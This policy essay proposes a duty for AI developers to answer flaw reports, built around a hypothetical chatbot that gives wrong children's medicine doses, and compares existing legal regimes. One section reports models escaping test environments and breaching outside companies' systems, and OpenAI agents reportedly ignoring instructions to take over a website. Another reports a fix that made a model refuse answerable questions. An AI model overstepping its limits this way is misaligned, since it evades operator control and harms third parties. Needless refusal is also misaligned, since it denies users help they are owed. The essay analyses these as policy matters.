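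Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply. A chatbot giving a wrong dose is not in itself a breach of the Act. For general-purpose models, Article 89 lets only companies that build products on the model complain to the AI Office. A pharmacy chain that built its own assistant on the model could use this right, but a pharmacist who only uses the chatbot could not. There appear to be no published figures on how authorities handle these complaints.

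### The test incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models entered outside systems during tests. It reviewed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which does not cover a separate incident that British government testers had reported. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

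The public learned about these incidents largely from the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily gave documents to the European Commission. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). She said on 9 October that the Commission had sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

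The Commission learned of another OpenAI case through an incident report. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that thousands of the company's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website in May. The public heard about the incident about four months later, when an account of it was published on 4 September. Three days after that, a Commission spokesman said that OpenAI had sent a report, but it is unclear when, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported promptly.

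Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 4 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations in the EU.

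### Does the AI Act cover an accident during a test?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies the main legal question as whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model's release. Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts the companies' tests outside the Act, but Bloomberg's sources told Stanciuc that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

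The Act partly supports each side. Article 2 does not exclude testing "in real world conditions", and the models did reach real companies. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accident does not fit that definition well. The Commission has a stronger argument under Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its release and use.

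The answer may also depend on whether the company had already released the model it was testing. If it had, the exclusion for work before release should not protect the company. The lawyers' objection is much stronger for an unreleased model.

American state law would probably not have required a report of the intrusions. In California, an autonomous cyberattack can count as a catastrophic risk only at a scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Nobody appears to have been injured, so the intrusions would not count as a reportable loss of control. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, so they do not seem to count as deception of the developer either. New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference, because the state uses the same definition.

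### Federal proposals

Three federal proposals from 2026 define a reportable incident more broadly. None appears to have become law.

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June. The bill would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, including models trying to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards, and cybersecurity threats to public safety (PYMNTS, *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents*, 2026). In the most serious cases, the department would have to inform Congress within 48 hours. The bill would probably have covered at least some of the summer's intrusions.

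The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, removes the requirement of death or injury. It defines critical safety incidents as unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Developers would report these incidents to the Commerce Department. The last category could cover a successful jailbreak, so a developer might have to report thousands of jailbreaks unless regulators set a threshold.

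U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would let companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers report confirmed or suspected incidents to NIST, but would not require them to. NIST would have a year to set up the system and open a public database, in which reports of the same incident would share an identifier. It would have to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident.

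The bill defines a safety incident as an event that "materially increases" the risk of endangering life, health, property or the environment. An update that introduced the dosing error could meet this definition before any child was hurt. The pharmacist's employer could report it, but the list of reporters does not clearly include a parent. The bill does not require the developer to act on the report. It was introduced on 21 July and has no co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026). H.R. 9333, the House bill for a national flaw database, is also voluntary.

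### A duty that depends on harm and knowledge

Suppose parents ask the chatbot about children's doses in the affected language 10,000 times a month. At an error rate of 3%, it gives 300 wrong doses a month. If one wrong dose in 1,000 leads to serious poisoning, the chatbot will on average give about 1,000 wrong doses, over more than three months, before the first reportable incident under Article 55. The developer could have known about the flaw from the first week without having to report it to anyone.

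The duty to report also depends on the developer learning of the poisoning. A hospital may treat the child without asking where the parents got the dose, and the parents may never contact the company. A developer that reads few complaints will discover fewer incidents and owe fewer reports. New York's "reasonable belief" standard makes it harder for a company to delay a report by leaving an investigation unfinished, but does not require it to look for incidents.

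If the pharmacist writes to the developer that a child is in hospital after following its chatbot's advice, the company will find it difficult to claim later that it did not know. Her letter would work somewhat like a notice under the Digital Services Act, which can give a host knowledge of illegal content. A letter sent a month earlier, reporting 1,000 test conversations but no injured child, would not start any of these deadlines.

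An emergency office cannot investigate every wrong answer from a chatbot with millions of users, and many minor reports could hide a serious one. That is a good reason to set the threshold high, but it is mainly an argument against reporting every wrong answer separately. A single report describing the dosing flaw and its frequency would replace 300 reports a month.

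## The regimes compared, and a design for AI flaws

Suppose the pharmacist has had 1,000 conversations with the chatbot about children's medicine in the affected language, and in 30 of them it named a dose ten times too high. The table compares the nine existing kinds of rule or channel that people might consider for such a report.

| Regime | Who reports | What triggers a duty | Deadline | Who is protected | Appeal | What enforces it |
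|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright notices | Owner or agent | Valid notice of infringing material | "Expeditiously" | The host | Counter-notice | Loss of the safe harbor |
| US defamation law | The person defamed | Possibly a letter about a false statement | None | Nobody | Courts | Damages |
| EU Digital Services Act | Anyone | Notice of a specific illegal item | "Timely" | The host | Platform, then an outside body | Fines up to 6% of turnover |
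| TAKE IT DOWN Act | The person shown, or someone they authorise | Valid request about an intimate image | 48 hours | The platform, for mistaken removals | None | $53,088 per violation |
| Coordinated disclosure | Any finder | Custom only | Mostly 45 to 90 days before publication | Nobody, unless the vendor promises | A coordinator may step in | Publication |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | Exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | 24 hours for a first warning | Nobody | None | Fines up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
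| AI companies' bug bounties | Outsiders who meet the rules | The company's own promise | About 3 business days to acknowledge, none to repair | Testers who follow the rules | None outside the company | Nothing outside the company |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Nothing | None | Reporters who stay anonymous | None | Nothing |
| AI incident laws | Developer | An incident, usually with serious harm | 24 hours to 15 days | The developer's confidential information | None | Fines |

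### Where the dosing report stops

The pharmacist cannot use the rules on copyright, defamation or intimate images, because she owns no copied work, nobody has damaged her reputation and she does not appear in an intimate image. Her report also fails under the Digital Services Act because a wrong dose is not illegal content.

CERT/CC could turn her away, and the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply, because no attacker is involved. A company running a bug bounty might make an exception for her. FLARE-AI would prepare the report for all three developers but cannot make any of them read it. The incident laws do not apply until a child is seriously ill, and even then the American ones would not cover the case.

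Coordinated disclosure still gives the pharmacist some leverage, because she can use it without a coordinator. She can tell the developer, wait 45 days and publish her results. Whether this works depends on how many people pay attention to one pharmacist's findings. None of the nine regimes both accepts reports from anyone about flaws that break no law, need no attacker and have not yet hurt anybody, and requires the developer to reply.

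### How many conversations prove a flaw, or a repair

At a 3% error rate, a developer needs 99 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, because the chance of seeing no errors in 99 conversations is 0.97 to the power 99, or just under 5%.

Showing that a repair has succeeded takes much more work. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 conversations without a wrong dose. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of *n* clean conversations is 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at about that number. Drug safety staff use the same arithmetic. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if none of *n* patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the upper limit on its risk is about 3 divided by *n*. If one wrong dose turns up in the retest, the developer needs about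 4,740 conversations in total to support the same claim.

These figures assume that whoever checks the answers notices every wrong dose. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) makes a similar calculation for people and software that look for faults in records of AI tests. A perfect reviewer would need 59 clean records to show that fewer than 5% contain a fault. The paper conservatively assumes that people catch 80% of faults and software catches 50%, which raises the number to about 75 for people and 120 for software. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who catches 80% of wrong doses would need about 3,750 clean conversations instead of 3,000.

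The choice of test questions can matter even more than their number. In *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts in which a carer asks what to do about a diabetic child's high blood sugar. They counted how often a model recommended insulin immediately without an adequate warning about insulin already in the child's body. With the basic prompts, the rate ranged from 34.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for ChatGPT's chat interface. Such failures were very rare in all four models tested with prompts that mentioned a recent meal or insulin dose. A developer that used only prompts of this second kind could honestly report almost no failures.

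A valid report about a model's behaviour therefore needs a rate and a test set. The pharmacist should state which product she used and when, supply every question and answer, including the 970 without the error, and explain how she decided that a dose was wrong. After a repair, the developer should rerun her questions and test new ones.

The simplest method needs 3,000 conversations, but better sampling can reduce that number. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that learns which questions a model tends to get wrong and then asks more of those. For one model and one type of question, it needed about 156 times fewer answers to reach the same confidence. That reduction is larger than is typical, and the tester has to correct for having chosen hard questions, or the result will exaggerate the error rate.

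A parent with one screenshot can't supply any of this. It would be a mistake to reject the screenshot, but unreasonable to start a legal deadline for every one. The developer could treat a screenshot as a tip, group it with similar tips, and run the 99 conversations itself once several parents have described the same problem.

### Ten thousand reports

Suppose a large developer receives 10,000 reports, of which 1% are valid. Its software filter passes 90% of the valid reports and wrongly passes 5% of the rest. Engineers then receive 90 valid reports and 495 invalid ones, or 585 in total. About 15% of the reports they receive are valid, and the filter has rejected 10 valid reports.

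Daniel Stenberg of the curl project wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every security report. At the low end, with three people spending half an hour each, 585 reports would take about 880 hours. Without the filter, 10,000 reports would take 15,000 hours.

The 1% figure is lower than the rates curl has seen. About 5% of the reports it received in the first half of 2025 were genuine vulnerabilities. In *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) says that one report out of seven was genuine in one week of April 2026. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes a batch of 45 findings from an AI scanner, of which the project confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered 36 to be ordinary bugs. Raising the share of valid reports can help more than improving the filter. If 5% of the developer's 10,000 reports were valid,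 the same filter would pass 925, and almost half of those would be valid. If only 1% were valid, a filter that passed half as many false reports would raise the valid share to just 27%.

Asking for proof is the obvious way to get useful reports. Google now prefers short reports with little more than a way to reproduce the bug, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026). The software company Nextcloud accepts AI-assisted reports only if the sender has checked them by hand and can show screenshots, as heise online's *Due to AI* reports. For a chatbot flaw, the equivalent proof is a complete log of the test.

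However, good reports can overwhelm their recipients too. By May 2026 curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) describes their quality as higher than ever. HackerOne stopped accepting submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty because AI was producing reports faster than recipients could sort them and fix the flaws, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026). A law that required developers to investigate every report separately would overwhelm them in the same way. Developers should have to assess each flaw once and send the result to everyone who reported it.

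Grouping would also keep some true reports from being discarded. If the filter has a 30% chance of passing a parent's brief complaint about the dose, it has about a 97% chance of passing at least one of ten such complaints, provided its mistakes are independent. Random checks of the discarded reports would help much less. An employee who rereads 500 of the 9,415 discarded reports will find 0.5 valid reports on average.

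Appeals are more efficient because people with good evidence know they have it. Suppose half of the ten wrongly rejected senders appeal, and 2% of the others do. The reviewers would get about 193 appeals, five of them justified. They could manage that many, although nobody knows how many people would appeal.

### A duty to answer

The rules below are inferences from the record of the older regimes and from the two calculations above. No legislature or research group appears to have proposed them as a package.

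A developer that receives a valid notice would have to answer it with reasons, but would not have to remove or block anything on demand. It could confirm the flaw, reject the report as outside any policy, or say that it could not reproduce the behaviour. The last answer would count only if the developer had run enough tests, roughly 3 divided by the reported rate. For the pharmacist's 3%, that means about 100 conversations, so the employee who closes the report after ten tries would be breaking the rule.

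The regime should penalize AI developers directly for failing to answer a flaw report or giving an empty answer. Immunity like that in copyright law would be a weak incentive while it is unclear what liability developers face.

Each stage would have its own deadline, counted from the notice.

| Stage | Severe: could kill or seriously injure someone | Moderate | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the notice | 1 business day | 3 business days | 3 business days |
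| Assess it and answer with reasons | 7 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| Reduce the danger, or explain why that is impossible | 10 days | 45 days | No deadline |
| Publish, if the details would not help an attacker | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Publish, if they would | 45 days, without the method if no fix exists | 90 days | 90 days |

Only the three business days have much precedent among AI companies, and the other numbers are judgments. A week should be long enough to run 1,000 conversations and have a pharmacist read the doubtful answers, but it may prove too short or too long. A permanent repair has no deadline, because retraining can take months and a rushed change can make the model worse.

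The publication deadlines follow Transluce's distinction between security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. They would apply to reporters as well as developers, so a company could not use a confidentiality agreement to postpone a warning indefinitely. The developer should also publish the reports it rejects, with private details removed. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* already commits the project to publishing every report, valid or not, after dealing with it.

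The reporter would suggest a severity rating, which would set the deadlines until the developer gave reasons for changing it. If the developer set the initial rating, it could give itself another 23 days to answer by calling the wrong dose "moderate". Some reporters will exaggerate, but the developer can correct that in its first reply.

### Who else has to act

Good-faith testers would be safe from account bans and from lawsuits by the developer, as long as they kept to the subject of their test, used invented data and stopped if they reached somebody else's data. The deployer would also have to accept notices, and forward them within two days when only the developer could repair the model. The pharmacist would then not have to find out which company trained the model behind an app.

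A developer that confirmed a transferable flaw would send the test set to a coordinator. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that recipients subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report about Llama 3.3. A report tagged "medical dosing" could reach developers whose models nobody had tested yet. Those developers would run the same questions and report their own error rates.

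There is more than anecdotal reason to expect different AI models to have the same medical flaws. Healey and colleagues found the insulin problem in every model and chat interface they tested, from two competing developers. Yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. With a ready-made test set, a developer could easily rule out a false alarm by running the questions and checking the answers.

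An outside panel, like the one Cattell and colleagues propose, would hear appeals from people whose reports the developer had rejected. It would decide severe cases within 14 days and publish its decisions. The developer would pay for each appeal unless it was clearly made in bad faith.

Punishment for bad reports should depend on dishonesty. Someone who invented conversations or knowingly hid the good answers could face a civil penalty. Someone who repeatedly sent worthless reports would lose priority and then have their reports suspended for a time. An honest tester whose result the developer could not reproduce would face no sanction. These sanctions will stop few determined spammers, since Stenberg found that people whose reputation suffers on HackerOne can open a new account. He also considered a refundable fee, but thought it rather hostile for an open project. A fee would be even worse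 for a worried parent. Most protection against spam would have to come from checking the required log against the developer's records.

### The pharmacist's report under these rules

The pharmacist sends her 1,000 conversations on day 0 and receives an acknowledgement the next business day. By day 7 the developer has repeated the test, confirmed a rate close to 3% and sent the questions to the coordinator. By day 10 it has changed the chatbot to direct parents to the packaging or a pharmacist instead of naming children's doses in that language. By day 14 it has told the public which product, language and subject are affected.

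The chatbot gives about 100 wrong doses in those ten days, at the rate of 300 a month assumed for the incident laws. That is still a lot, but far fewer than the 1,000 or so it could give before the first report under Article 55 of the EU AI Act. The two competitors start testing their own products for the error in the second week instead of waiting for somebody to discover it.

The developer can restore the answers when it has a repair and about 3,000 clean conversations to support it. If it later releases a new version of the model, it runs the test again.

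### Cost to small developers

A company with five employees cannot meet a seven-day deadline as easily as Google can. Stenberg wrote in 2025 that curl's security team had seven members, some of whom might have only three hours a week for the project. By May 2026 he was spending nearly all his working time on reports. A legal penalty for lateness would be unfair to volunteers like these.

Checking the answers would probably cost a small company much more than running the tests. At an assumed price of one cent per answer, 3,000 conversations cost $30, but a person spending 30 seconds on each answer would need 25 hours to check them. The company could use software to check most of the answers. Healey and colleagues used a language model to judge answers and found that it agreed closely with a human reviewer about which were unsafe.

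The deadlines for severe flaws should apply to every company that offers a product to the public, because even a five-person company might sell a chatbot specifically for parents of sick children. The other deadlines should apply only to large companies, much as the Digital Services Act exempts small companies from some of its duties. Small companies would still need a contact address, and the coordinator could run tests for them, paid for by a levy on large developers. People who publish a model for free and do not run a service would only have to acknowledge notices and pass on warnings.

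This would leave moderate flaws in small products without a deadline. That seems acceptable as a starting point, because small developers who could not follow the regime would mostly send late replies and worthless form letters.

### Repairs that block good answers

A developer facing a ten-day deadline may choose the crudest available fix, which can turn out badly. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 230 questions about whether an adult could take another dose of paracetamol or ibuprofen. The models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the rules prohibited.

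The researchers then added a checklist to the prompt covering earlier doses, timing and missing information. It reduced false approvals in all eight models. In GPT-5.4-mini they fell from 22.8% to zero, which would look like a complete success to anyone who counted only dangerous answers. But the model's overall accuracy fell from 62.2% to 30.9%, slightly worse than answering "yes" to every question. It had become overcautious, often answering that there was too little information to decide when there was enough.

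A less drastic change worked better. When Kousar and colleagues supplied the official dosing facts as well as the checklist, the same model approved 14.9% of prohibited doses and kept an accuracy of 60.4%. This made the assistant much more useful, but it was still far too dangerous to trust with a dose.

The retest should therefore include questions that the chatbot ought to answer, and the developer should publish the share it gets right, gets wrong and refuses. Users should also be able to report a needless refusal as a flaw. A temporary block on questions about children's doses is easy to justify because parents can read the packaging or call a pharmacist. A block would be harder to justify on a subject where people have no other source of help.

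The duty to answer reduces the pressure to block but doesn't remove it. A company will still fear bad publicity more than the annoyance of parents who get no answer and don't complain. Publishing refusal rates would at least make those refusals visible.

### Models that nobody can recall

If the dosing error is in a model whose weights people have downloaded, the developer cannot correct every copy within the ten-day deadline. It can release a corrected version, add a warning to the download page and notify the companies it knows are using the model. The law should require no more than that, because a penalty for failing to correct copies on other people's computers would only punish developers for publishing weights.

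Deployers can do more because they control what their customers see. A company that has built a pharmacy assistant on an open model, for example, can filter the answers even if it cannot retrain the model. The company's ten-day deadline should start when it receives the notice. Someone who runs the model on a laptop can be protected only by hearing about the problem, so early publication is more valuable for open models than for closed ones.

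The opposite is true of a jailbreak. Once people know how to get weapon instructions from a downloaded model, the developer cannot fix the copies they already have. The coordinator could tell the public that the weakness exists and keep the method secret for as long as that seemed useful, but this would not make the existing copies safe. A reporting regime comes too late to solve that problem, which the developer has to consider before releasing the weights.

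### Flaws with no known fix

Some flaws may survive every repair the developer tries. In the experiments by Kousar and colleagues, the eight models still approved between 10.5% and 51.8% of prohibited doses when given both the checklist and the dosing facts. Most of the models were small or mid-priced, so stronger ones may do better, but the result shows that giving a model the correct rule does not ensure that the model will apply it.

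A developer can still reduce the danger of a flaw it can't repair. It can restrict what the system answers on the subject, refer the user to a person, or use ordinary software to calculate the dose. When Kousar and colleagues tried a program that extracted the details with fixed rules, it could process only 16.5% of the questions. A form asking parents for the child's weight and the time of the last dose would avoid much of that difficulty, because the program would not have to interpret free text.

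The weak point of the proposed rules is that a developer can respond by explaining why nothing can be done. It could send everyone the same explanation and leave the flaw in place for years. The explanation should therefore be public, open to appeal and valid for only 90 days, after which the developer would have to run the test again and justify its inaction with the new figures. If the danger is serious and the developer still won't restrict the feature, somebody would need the power to order it off the market. That is a matter for product safety law and a larger step than requiring an answer.
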